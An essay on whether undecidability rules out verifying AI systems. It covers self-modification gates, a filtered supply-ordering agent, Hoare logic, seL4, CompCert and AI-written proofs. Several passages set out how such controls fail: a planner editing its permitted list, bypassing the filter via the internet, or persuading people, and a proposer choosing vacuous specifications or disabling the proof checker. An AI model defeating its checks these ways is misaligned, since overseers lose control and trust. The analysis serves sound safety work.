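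Letting the gate flip coins does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops with a verdict, and has at most a 1/3 chance of being wrong about any candidate. Because it always stops, only finitely many sequences of coin flips are possible for a given candidate. A deterministic program could try all of them, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

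Hiding the gate's code is more useful, because a proposer who cannot see it cannot build the candidate described above. But that candidate still exists, so the gate still isn't sound and complete for every candidate. The protection may also weaken over time, because a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate by querying it, observing which proposals it accepts, or reading leaked reviews. A gate that remembers earlier candidates also fails on at least one candidate for each state of its memory.

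Their theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a human being, because such a gate is not a computable procedure in their sense. They treat this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But if Fox's physical version of the Church–Turing thesis is true, a Turing machine could in principle simulate the human reviewer. The reviewer and the gate would then together be a computable procedure, and if the reviewer always reached a verdict, some candidate would defeat that procedure. Building this candidate by their method would require putting a working simulation of the reviewer inside it, which is far beyond what a proposer could do by reading a gate's source code.

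### "All programs" and "this program"

These theorems show that no single method works for every program, but they do not imply that a particular program is impossible to verify. For any given program, some method trivially gives the right answer, because a procedure that always answers "safe" and one that always answers "unsafe" cannot both be wrong. The hard part is knowing which one is right, and the theorems do not show that nobody can know this about the program at hand.

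The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argued that an agent cannot reliably tell from source code which decision rule another agent uses, or even which one it uses itself. One reply noted that a program consisting only of "return 0" obviously halts, although the halting problem has no general solution. Another pointed to languages such as Coq, whose checker accepts only programs that halt. The post's argument would hold for an agent that had to analyse whatever code anyone might send it.

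A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and halts after writing at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the best known five-state machine, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody had yet proved that about 40 other five-state machines run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining cases with a proof checked in Coq, confirming that the 1989 machine is a busy beaver. As Alfonseca and colleagues explain, undecidability does not prevent anyone from solving the problem for a given number of states, but it does mean that the methods must become more complex, without limit, as that number grows.

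They nevertheless set formal verification aside, arguing that it works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computable procedure) and would take the state of the world as its input. But programmers can already prove things about ordinary programs written in Turing-complete languages, such as the plan-picker. A superintelligence's ability to simulate any other program doesn't rule out such proofs either. For example, a machine could simulate any program it receives and then report only "yes" or "no", and someone could prove from its code that it never reports anything else. Their point about the state of the world is stronger, because a "yes" might still lead someone to do something terrible. But that is a problem of specifying harm, which they assume at the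 start has already been solved.

A given proof system cannot settle whether some individual programs ever stop. One example is a program that searches through every proof in a standard system of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the system is consistent, the program will run forever, but the system cannot prove this, because Kurt Gödel showed that it cannot prove its own consistency. A self-modification could be safe but unprovable for a similar reason. But an agent can reject such a change and look for another that it can prove safe.

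### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if a system will keep a safety property when it modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the text of any program into the text of its successor. A program is safe if it has the safety property P, which a program that returns nothing lacks. He assumes that the function a successor computes depends only on the function the old program computed, that a program that returns nothing is still unsafe after the change, and that at least one safe program becomes unsafe.

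He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves the program's status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under Φ. This property is semantic under his first assumption. It is also non-trivial, because the program that returns nothing has it and the safe program that becomes unsafe does not.

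He concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after the next change. He also concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

Neither conclusion follows, and his own example shows why the first does not. There, a program is safe if it returns an output for every input. The rule Φ keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes it run forever on all other inputs. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe at the next step, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict that it will be unsafe after the change. His theorem still holds for this rule, but only because no algorithm can decide in general which programs are safe before the change.

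A different rule is a counterexample to the second conclusion. Suppose the definition of safety stays the same and each new program first runs the old one on the input 0. If the result is 0, the new program runs forever. Otherwise, it runs the old program on the input it actually received and adds 1 to the result. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem, since a program that returns nothing still returns nothing, and a program that always returns 0 becomes one that never returns anything. If the first program always returns 1, its successors always return 2, 3, 4, and so on. The system never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it will always be safe, because whenever a program returns the same positive number for every input, its successor returns the next number for every input.

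Some version of Gumbau Mezquita's claim is true if the algorithm has to handle every possible rule. A rule could turn a safe program into one that runs e on x before doing anything useful, so deciding whether the successor is safe would require deciding whether e halts on x. He requires only that Φ be computable and always give a result. He accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small, fixed set of changes, though he thinks such a system would lose some of its capacity to improve itself. The counterexample shows that even a system within the theorem's scope can be certified as safe if its starting point and rule are chosen carefully. That system is only a toy, and proving anything similar about a capable system may be much harder, but not merely because the system keeps changing.

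Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. He argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks can observe only part of that system's behaviour, so it could miss a violation in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this would itself be a general, self-modifying AI and would need its own supervisor. However, besides observing a program's outputs, a supervisor can check a proof about the program's text, and such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. The proof checker can be a short program that never modifies itself, even if the proof is about a large, powerful program. His argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, so it does not apply to a chain of supervisors with a fixed proof checker at the top.

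## The reply that designed programs can be known in advance

Computability theory rules out a method for predicting what every program will do, but engineers rarely need one, because they choose which programs to build. Yudkowsky (2006) makes this reply in the draft chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He notes that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can predict whether an arbitrary system will perform even simple multiplication, but engineers still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they can understand.

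An engineer who cannot prove that a design works can drop it and try another. She will discard some designs that would have worked, so her procedure is sound but not complete. This does no harm as long as she eventually finds a design that she can prove correct and that is good enough for the job.

Yudkowsky compares this with building a bridge. A civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry 30-ton vehicles, and never has to judge whether an arbitrary structure would. He can also leave a safety margin, so he needs to know only that the bridge will hold at least 30 tons, not the exact weight at which it would collapse. Yudkowsky warns that establishing even this vaguer claim rigorously may take as much theory as an exact calculation.

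A program written by a person isn't necessarily designed in this sense, because a programmer may adjust a routine until it passes her tests without learning why it works. *Search versus design*, an essay on how people come to trust what they build, explains that the American aviation regulator approves a new aircraft based on both tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. People can come to trust such a design one layer at a time, whereas something found by an automated search may have no layers to inspect. A proof often has to start from a description of the parts and how they work, although the description is not itself a proof.

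The reply therefore helps only those who build in this way, and Yudkowsky did not assume that AI researchers would. He feared they might accumulate algorithms that happened to work, without understanding the combined system, and then believe for no good reason that it would be friendly.

### From computer chips to self-modifying agents

People often tell Yudkowsky that a friendly AI is impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraints its makers put there. He first answers that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to, as the murder pill example shows. But an agent that wants to keep its goals might still make a mistake while modifying itself. To address this, he turns to how engineers verify chips.

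A company that makes a chip with 155 million transistors cannot patch it afterwards, so its engineers prove the design correct beforehand. People are too unreliable to check a proof of ten billion steps, and automatic provers working alone have too many possible steps to search. The engineers therefore choose the intermediate results, a complex program fills in the formal proof between them, and a simple program checks every step. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might invent large designs as people do and check them as reliably as a machine. Its goals could then remain "knowably stable" through many self-modifications.

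He wants such high reliability because small risks compound over many changes. Suppose an agent makes a million changes, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining its goals. The chance that its goals survive is 0.9999 to the millionth power, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For a 99% chance of survival, the risk from each change would have to be about 1 in 100 million, which is far too low for a few thousand trial runs to establish.

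However, even a million flawless proofs will not correct an error in the specification. Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, in which the code does not work as its builders think, from philosophical failure, in which they build the wrong thing and would help nobody even if they succeeded. The comparison with chips is much more encouraging about technical failure than about philosophical failure, because multiplication has an exact definition and nobody has a comparable definition of what would benefit humanity.

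Yudkowsky offers the idea as one possibility and does not develop it. He argues that anyone who calls friendly AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. This is correct, but it puts the burden of proof on the critics without showing that a counterexample exists. He concedes that the problem might be too hard for humans, but thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable and nobody will solve it in time.

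### Legal moves from an unpredictable player

The proof that a chess program will make only legal moves can be very short. Suppose the program lists every legal move in the current position, gives each a score, and plays the one with the highest score. If the list is correct and the program always picks from it, every move will be legal. The proof doesn't depend on how the program calculates the scores, so it applies equally to a program that scores moves at random and to one that could beat the world champion.

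Some people object that this is possible only because the program isn't truly intelligent. They argue that nobody could prove a human player will make only legal moves, since he might cheat while his opponent looks away, and that an intelligent machine could do the same. In their view, a rigid limit on what a system can do shows that it is not intelligent.

But a process can seemingly choose moves well even if its outputs are limited. When a grandmaster plays on a website that rejects illegal moves, every move that reaches the board is legal, and the restriction does not make the grandmaster less intelligent.

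The objection is right, though, that proving all the machine's moves legal does not rule out other kinds of cheating. The grandmaster could secretly consult a chess program on another computer, and a machine that could do more than move pieces might threaten its opponent. Ruling this out would require showing either that the machine can act only by moving pieces or that it would not try to cheat.

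Yudkowsky's chapter has an example of how knowing what someone wants can help predict an outcome. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. His confidence depends on assumptions about what the friend wants and how well the friend knows the roads. The proof about legal moves needs no such assumptions, but it establishes much less, because a program that makes only legal moves may lose every game.

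### A proof about an agent with an unpredictable planner

The same method works for agents that act outside a game. Suppose a small firm uses an agent to order its supplies. An unpredictable planner proposes actions, and an outer routine decides which of them the agent takes. The firm has drawn up a list of permitted actions, which are to order up to £500 of goods from any of three named suppliers, or to order nothing. Ordering nothing is the null action. Whenever the agent has to act, the outer routine does the following:

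1. It starts the planner and stops it after ten seconds if it has not finished.
2. If the planner has proposed an action, the outer routine checks whether that action is on the list, and takes it if it is.
3. If there is no proposal, or the proposal is not on the list, the outer routine takes the null action.

The agent will take only permitted actions, whatever the planner does. This can be proved from the outer routine, which acts only in steps 2 and 3. In step 2 it acts only after finding the action on the list, and in step 3 it takes the null action, which is also on the list. It always reaches one of these two outcomes, because the planner gets at most ten seconds and the check always finishes.

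This proof uses no facts about the planner, which could be a random number generator or a superintelligence, so it still holds if the agent replaces its planner. The firm could know today that no future rewrite of the planner will lead to a forbidden order, without reading any of those rewrites or running them on a copy. But the firm would not know whether a new planner was better than the old one. A planner that never finished would satisfy the guarantee, even though it would never order the paper the firm needs.

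The proof depends on the check always finishing. Looking up a supplier and comparing a price with £500 takes only a moment, but checking whether an order would ever lead to harm might require simulating its consequences indefinitely. The firm could set a time limit for the check too and reject any order still unsettled at the end, but it would then lose some good orders.

The planner must also be unable to write to the outer routine. If it could edit the list, stop the clock or alter an order after the check, the guarantee would fail. It would also fail if the planner had its own internet connection, because it could then place orders that bypass the outer routine. The hardware and operating system have to prevent all this, so the firm also needs good evidence that they do.

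Finally, the list has to capture what matters, which is the hardest condition to meet. Nothing so far stops the agent from placing a £500 order a thousand times in one day. The firm can fix this by keeping a running total and rejecting any order that would take the day's spending above £2,000. The total starts at zero and no accepted order can push it past the limit, so the agent can never spend more than that in a day. Other gaps are harder to close. If a hospital is running out of oxygen, ordering nothing is not a safe default. And if the list let the agent send people any message, the check would achieve very little, because the agent could persuade someone else to place a forbidden order.

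### "Turing-complete or provable, but never both"

Some critics claim that a system can be Turing-complete or provable, but never both. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) takes a related view, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and that powerful AI models will therefore be unpredictable. Gumbau Mezquita similarly claims that the expressive power that makes a system general also makes it unverifiable, a principle he calls the Expressivity Invariant.

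The firm's agent is a counterexample to the critics' claim. Its planner can be any program in a Turing-complete language. The outer routine stops the planner after ten seconds, but the planner can save its work and resume the next time the agent has to act. With unlimited memory and enough turns, it could carry out any computation and report the answer by ordering from one supplier for "yes" and another for "no". The agent as a whole is therefore Turing-complete, yet it provably never places an order that is not on the list.

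Like the robot car that runs red lights if a simulated machine halts, the planner could order from the third supplier only if some other program halts, so no method can tell for every planner whether the agent will ever order from that supplier. The same is true of more important questions, such as whether the orders will serve the firm's interests. The outer routine can guarantee only what it can enforce by accepting or rejecting one action at a time. To learn more, someone has to understand the planner. The reply is still right in a weaker form, because they will have a much better chance of understanding the planner if it is a designed program too.

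So even if Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues are right that powerful AI will be unpredictable, some guarantees about it would still be possible. The important question is whether those guarantees are strong enough to be worth having.

### Building only from proved components

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose a general way to build verifiable AI systems. They assume a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. No general procedure can decide, for every AI system, whether J would approve all its outputs. They therefore recommend starting with a finite stock of models whose outputs J would provably always approve, and combining them only by operations that provably preserve this property. Even a finite stock yields infinitely many systems, because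 designers can combine its members any number of times.

The choice of operations matters as much as the choice of models. Suppose J approves an output if it is a valid probability, meaning a number from 0 to 1. The average of two probabilities is always valid, but their sum may not be, since 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input is L bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply J to every result. In practice, this is infeasible even for black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, because 256 bits allow about 10⁷⁷ different images.

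Their more practical proposal is a filter that applies J to each output and replaces any that J rejects with an acceptable dummy output. This is the outer routine again, with J in place of the list. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3. A final step that replaces numbers above 1 with 1 and numbers below 0 with 0 ensures a valid probability, but does not make the network better at recognising cats.

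Halting matters less here than the title of Melo and colleagues' paper suggests. The program described earlier, which simulates another program for n steps, always halts, yet no method can decide for all such programs whether they are harmless on every input. Halting makes the question decidable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The filter needs an output to evaluate, but a time limit and a dummy output can provide one even if the model would run forever. Melo and colleagues accept that a system that halts may still be misaligned, and they regard writing J as the main practical difficulty.

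Melo and colleagues also explain how a loop can remove the guarantee. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, even though each call ends. J would also have judged only the separate outputs, not what the agent does with them over many calls. They suggest adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a certain number of steps.

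Another of their suggestions is to make the agent prefer to stop. If R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that depends on the time t, the agent's utility is

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t).

They require C to keep rising and, after some point, to exceed every possible reward. These conditions are not quite enough to make the agent stop. Suppose an agent that stops after t steps gets a reward of 10 − 2/t and pays a cost of 11 − 1/t. The cost keeps rising and is always greater than any possible reward, but the utility is −1 − 1/t, which also keeps rising, so the agent would always do better by continuing for one more step. The exponential cost that they recommend in practice avoids this problem if rewards are bounded, but it still works only for an agent that reliably maximises its utility, whereas a counter that the agent cannot alter does not depend on what the agent wants.

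Gumbau Mezquita objects that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever configuration it produces next, not only the one already checked. This is a strong objection to exhaustive checking, because every change would require a new check. It is weaker against building from components proved to have the desired property. If each self-modification only combines such components by operations that preserve the property, every successor will have it too. The designer then only has to show that the agent can never leave the set of machines in which it started, rather than verify all possible machines.

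However, an agent that could rewrite its own filter could delete it, and the proof would not apply to the successor. The firm's agent avoids this because its outer routine never changes. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement, known as shielding, in which a rigid monitor surrounds the agent. He compares it to limiting self-modification to a small, fixed set of changes, but the set doesn't have to be small. The firm's agent can replace its planner with any program, as long as it doesn't change the outer routine.

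He is right that shielding has a drawback. If the firm's list leaves out a cheaper supplier or includes a dishonest one, improving the planner will not correct the list. Somebody at the firm has to change it, or the agent needs permission to do so. An agent with that permission would have to judge whether the new list was better than the old one, and the proof about the outer routine cannot help with that because it takes the list as given.

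## How a program is verified without being run

The proof about the firm's ordering agent was short because the outer routine handles one action at a time, so a reader can follow every path through it. Loops are harder because they may repeat any number of times, and nobody can follow every repetition. Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, published the standard way to reason about loops in 1969.

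A claim in Hoare's logic has the form

{P} C {Q}.

Here C is a piece of a program, P is a precondition and Q is a postcondition. The claim means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end.

### The lowest cost in a list

At the core of the plan-picker's one-pass routine is a loop that finds the lowest cost in a list. (The full routine also remembers which plan has that cost.) If the costs are a[0] to a[n−1], the loop works like this:

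1. Set m to a[0] and i to 1.
2. While i is less than n, compare a[i] with m. If a[i] is smaller, set m to a[i]. Then add 1 to i.
3. Return m.

The precondition is that the list contains at least one cost. The postcondition is that m is on the list and that nothing on the list is smaller than m. The postcondition needs both parts, because a routine that always returned 0 would satisfy the second part on any list of positive costs.

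The proof depends on an invariant, which is a statement that is true before the loop starts and that every pass keeps true. Here the invariant is that m is the lowest of the i costs read so far. Before the first pass, i is 1 and the routine has read only a[0], which is also the value of m. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of some pass. If a[i] is smaller than m, it is smaller than every cost read before it, and the routine sets m to a[i]. Otherwise, m is still the lowest. In both cases m is the lowest of i + 1 costs, so the invariant is true again once the routine adds 1 to i. The loop ends when i reaches n. By then the routine has read the whole list, so m is the lowest cost on it.

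This shows only that the answer is right if the loop halts. The loop does halt, because n − i is a whole number that falls by 1 on every pass, and the loop stops when n − i reaches 0.

Much of this reasoning is mechanical. For example, to find what must be true before the routine adds 1 to i, a tool can take what must be true afterwards and replace i with i + 1. Edsger Dijkstra developed this into a method for working backwards through a whole program. Finding the invariant, however, usually takes ingenuity. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, distinguishes two kinds of tool. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes the invariant beside the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove the rest. In Lean, she guides the proof herself with a script of commands.

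If a solver fails to find a proof, the program may be wrong, but the invariant may also be too weak or the solver may have run out of time. Since Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always gives the right verdict, people who build verifiers generally aim for soundness and accept that their tools will reject some correct programs.

### A fault that a thousand tests miss

Suppose a programmer sets m to 999,999 at the start, assuming that some plan will always cost less, and sets i to 0 so that the loop still reads every item. She tries the routine on a thousand lists of office supplies that cost between £1 and £5,000, and it passes every test. But if the list contains two building projects that cost £1,200,000 and £1,500,000, the routine returns 999,999, which is not the cost of either.

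She would have found this fault if she had tried to prove the routine correct. The old invariant fails before the first pass, because the routine hasn't read any costs yet and m cannot be the lowest of them. The closest statement that every pass preserves is that m is the lowest of 999,999 and the costs read so far. When the loop ends, this gives

m = min(999,999, a[0], …, a[n−1]),

which is the lowest cost on the list only if at least one plan costs £999,999 or less. This is the precondition she had assumed without writing it down. She can now add it to the specification and prove that every part of the program that calls the routine respects it, or she can go back to starting with a[0].

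### Proving less with less effort

Programmers often don't need a full proof, and they can establish some useful properties automatically. The most familiar method is a type system, which sorts values into kinds such as numbers, text and lists. The compiler rejects any program that might use a value of the wrong kind, for instance by comparing a cost with a supplier's name. It also rejects some harmless programs, such as some whose offending line would never run. In some languages the programmer can also define a type for non-empty lists, and the compiler then enforces the lowest-cost routine's precondition at every call.

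Abstract interpretation analyzes all of a program's runs at once by tracking descriptions of values, such as ranges, instead of the values. Suppose every cost is between 1 and 5,000. In the correct routine, m starts in this range and each pass either keeps it or replaces it with another cost, so the result must also be in the range. For the routine that starts m at 999,999, a simple tool merges the starting value with the values m may take later and concludes that the result is between 1 and 999,999. This is true but imprecise, so the tool would warn that the result might exceed 5,000, although this never happens on a non-empty list of such costs. More detailed descriptions cause fewer false alarms but take longer to compute.

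Model checking explores every state that a finite model of a system can reach. It is especially good at finding timing faults. Suppose the firm runs two copies of its ordering agent, which share the daily limit of £2,000 and have already spent £1,600. Each copy is considering a £300 order. Both read the total, work out that the order would bring it to £1,900, and go ahead, so the firm spends £2,200. Tests might never reproduce this timing, but a model checker tries every possible sequence of steps and reports one that breaks the limit. The main difficulty with model checking is the number of states, since 30 yes-or-no variables already have more than a billion combinations. The result applies to the real system only if the model includes everything that matters.

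### Comparing a new version with the old one

With all these methods, somebody has to state what the program should do, but for equivalence checking the old program is enough. The checker gives both versions the same unknown input and tries to prove that their outputs cannot differ. For two circuits, it can connect each pair of corresponding outputs to a component that gives 1 when they differ, then search for an input that produces a 1. For programs with loops, it usually needs an invariant that relates the variables of one version to those of the other.

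Proving that a rewrite leaves every output unchanged is the method most directly relevant to self-modification. People may be content with the agent they have without being able to define good behaviour for it. Such a proof shows that the new program preserves every semantic property of the old one, including those nobody has thought to write down.

For the plan-picker, the check would fail at first, because the two routines break ties differently. The programmer could fix this by having the faster routine switch to a new plan whenever it costs no more than the current one. Or she could decide that ties don't matter, and ask only for a proof that both routines return plans of equal cost.

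However, a rewrite that preserves every output also keeps the program's mistakes, so an agent limited to such rewrites could become faster or use less memory but could not learn to make better decisions. A faster planner may also change the agent's behavior, even though it computes the same function as the old one. The firm's outer routine stops the planner after ten seconds, so the faster planner may finish a proposal that the old one would have had to abandon, and the agent would then place different orders.

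A looser comparison allows some improvements. For example, if the old routine's plans are only fairly cheap, the programmer could ask for a proof that the new routine never returns a more expensive plan than the old one for any list. She still would not need a full specification, but she would need to be confident that a cheaper plan is really better.

### Making the proposer supply the proof

The agent that approves a rewrite doesn't have to find the proof itself. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code for computers that receive programs from untrusted senders. The receiver publishes a safety rule, and the sender attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The receiver works out from the program's text what must be proved, checks that the attached proof establishes it, and only then runs the program. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either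 the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rule.

The arrangement is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose a prover has ten possible moves at each step and the shortest proof takes 50 steps. The prover may have to search a great many of the 10⁵⁰ sequences of that length. The checker reads 50 lines and confirms that each follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that it is a needle. He says that 300 lines of Python are enough for the check. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that Appel and colleagues had earlier tried to find out how small a checker for proof-carrying machine code could be.

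A proof checker used as a gate always reaches a verdict, because every proof is finite. Moser and colleagues describe a candidate that makes itself worthless if the gate accepts it. A sound checker rejects this candidate, because nobody can supply a valid proof that it is an improvement.

### An operating-system kernel

These methods also work on programs far larger than a loop. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel meets its specification. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Their kernel, also called seL4, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof was 200,000 lines long. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counted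 7,500 lines of the C as verified.

Klein and colleagues used a method called refinement. They showed that the C code can do only what a detailed design allows, and that this design can do only what a simpler, abstract specification allows. Given their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, this means that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it eventually returns.

Most of the work concerned invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. One is that every reference the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type. Every operation in the kernel must preserve all the invariants, whereas the lowest-cost routine has only one loop and one invariant for it to preserve.

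Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, although 9 of these went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects before verification of the C code began in earnest. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but some of these could crash the kernel or make it insecure.

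Klein and colleagues also recorded how much work it took to change the kernel and prove it correct again, as an agent would have to do if it proved its self-modifications correct. They took a day to add a system call that combined several existing ones, and less than a person-week to adjust the proof. Another change, to the way programs reply to messages, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of the work needed to verify it. An agent would find its own modifications easier to verify if its parts shared few invariants.

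*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proofs to the machine code and to the rules that control which programs can reach which data. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel. This is the project's own count, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proofs made a difference.

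### A compiler and the arithmetic in chips

A proof about C code may not hold for the machine code if the compiler makes mistakes. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, described part of the compiler now known as CompCert and a machine-checked proof that this part preserves the meaning of programs. Monniaux (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, gives the full theorem. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, put the effort at four person-years and 50,000 lines of proof and program text.

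CompCert is a program that rewrites other programs, and its proof covers every rewrite it makes. The seL4 team instead uses an ordinary compiler and then verifies its output for this one kernel with an automatic tool, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains. A self-modifying agent could take either approach. It needs no further proof for each change if it uses a rewriter that somebody has proved correct, but it has to check every result if it uses one that nobody understands.

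In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on randomly generated C programs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code for some valid program. But after devoting about six CPU-years to CompCert, they found no wrong-code errors in its early 2011 development version.

People have since found errors in CompCert outside the proved part. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly, and two others whose formal descriptions omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer added that random testing had found programs on which the compiler stopped with an internal error. These internal errors do not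 contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds and would hold even for a compiler that refused every program.

Engineers now rely on CompCert where mistakes could do serious harm. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use in control software for nuclear safety, where the engineers use none of CompCert's unproved extensions.

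Arithmetic circuits are good candidates for proof because their specifications are exact and nobody could test all their inputs. A circuit that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. In 1994, users learned that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table lacked several entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would trigger the fault, and set aside $475 million to deal with it. Soon afterwards, J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann produced a machine-checked proof that the division program in AMD's K5 chip rounds its results correctly. For the Core i7, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel verified the whole unit that carries out the processor's basic operations, mainly by simulating it with symbols in place of specific bit values, so that one simulation covers many inputs. This took about 20 person-years,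 and they dropped the usual coverage-driven tests of that unit.

### Proofs written by AI

Verification has remained rare largely because it takes so much skilled labour, which language models may reduce. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could write both a program and a proof that it meets the specification. At least one of the nine models tested succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

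Models are better at completing proofs about programs that already exist. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best success rate on DafnyBench, a set of 782 such programs, rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model and 96% for all their models combined. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that verified 92.7% of the programs with one model.

Models that had only one attempt still failed on harder problems. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 1,006 programming-competition problems. Given a description in English, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of them but an adequate specification for only 57.16%. Given both the code and the specification, it found a proof for 13.82%. It completed all three tasks together for 6.76%.

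Within months, the company Asymptotic reported proofs for the entire benchmark. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all at a median cost of $1.20 each. The company was testing its own product, and the conditions were much easier than if each agent had only a single attempt, because agents could submit up to 40 versions of a proof, see the errors, and consult worked examples.

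Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's original task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. This suggests the improvement came mostly from a newer model and the chance to correct mistakes, rather than from Lean. The model may also have seen the published proofs during training, although nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. The longest program in VeriContest has 334 lines, so these results do not show that an AI could verify a kernel whose parts depend on one another.

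### Verified against the wrong specification

As proofs become easier to produce, errors become more likely to be in the specification than in the proof. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful results, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Xie and colleagues had experts review their specifications, then tested whether the specifications would reject wrong answers, and found 60 that did not. In one problem, the program had to return the first and last positions of a number in a list, and the specification accepted the wrong answer of −9 and −8.

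*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the lowest-cost routine. A program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though it should return 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also recreated an earlier system for producing verified code and ran it on HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification, though the researchers caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference. Their own system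 required one, yet 11% to 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

A gate that accepts any change marked "verified" could therefore accept changes that nobody has proved anything useful about. The danger is greater if the proposer also writes the specification, since it can choose one that is easy to satisfy. Bursuc and colleagues prevented models from altering the specifications and looked for commands that switch off the proof checker. Equivalence checking avoids this problem because the old program serves as the specification, and the proposer cannot choose what it does.

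A specification can also be correct but guarantee less than it seems to. A general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that compressing less than a gibibyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original (Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reproduces the theorem). A program that left the data uncompressed would also satisfy this theorem, and the theorem does not cover damaged files from another program. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested the library on many generated inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every compiled Lean program depends. In *Formally Verified Code*, Bowne and Spindler (2026) counted two bugs after 105 million runs, both outside the verified code.

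### What people still have to trust

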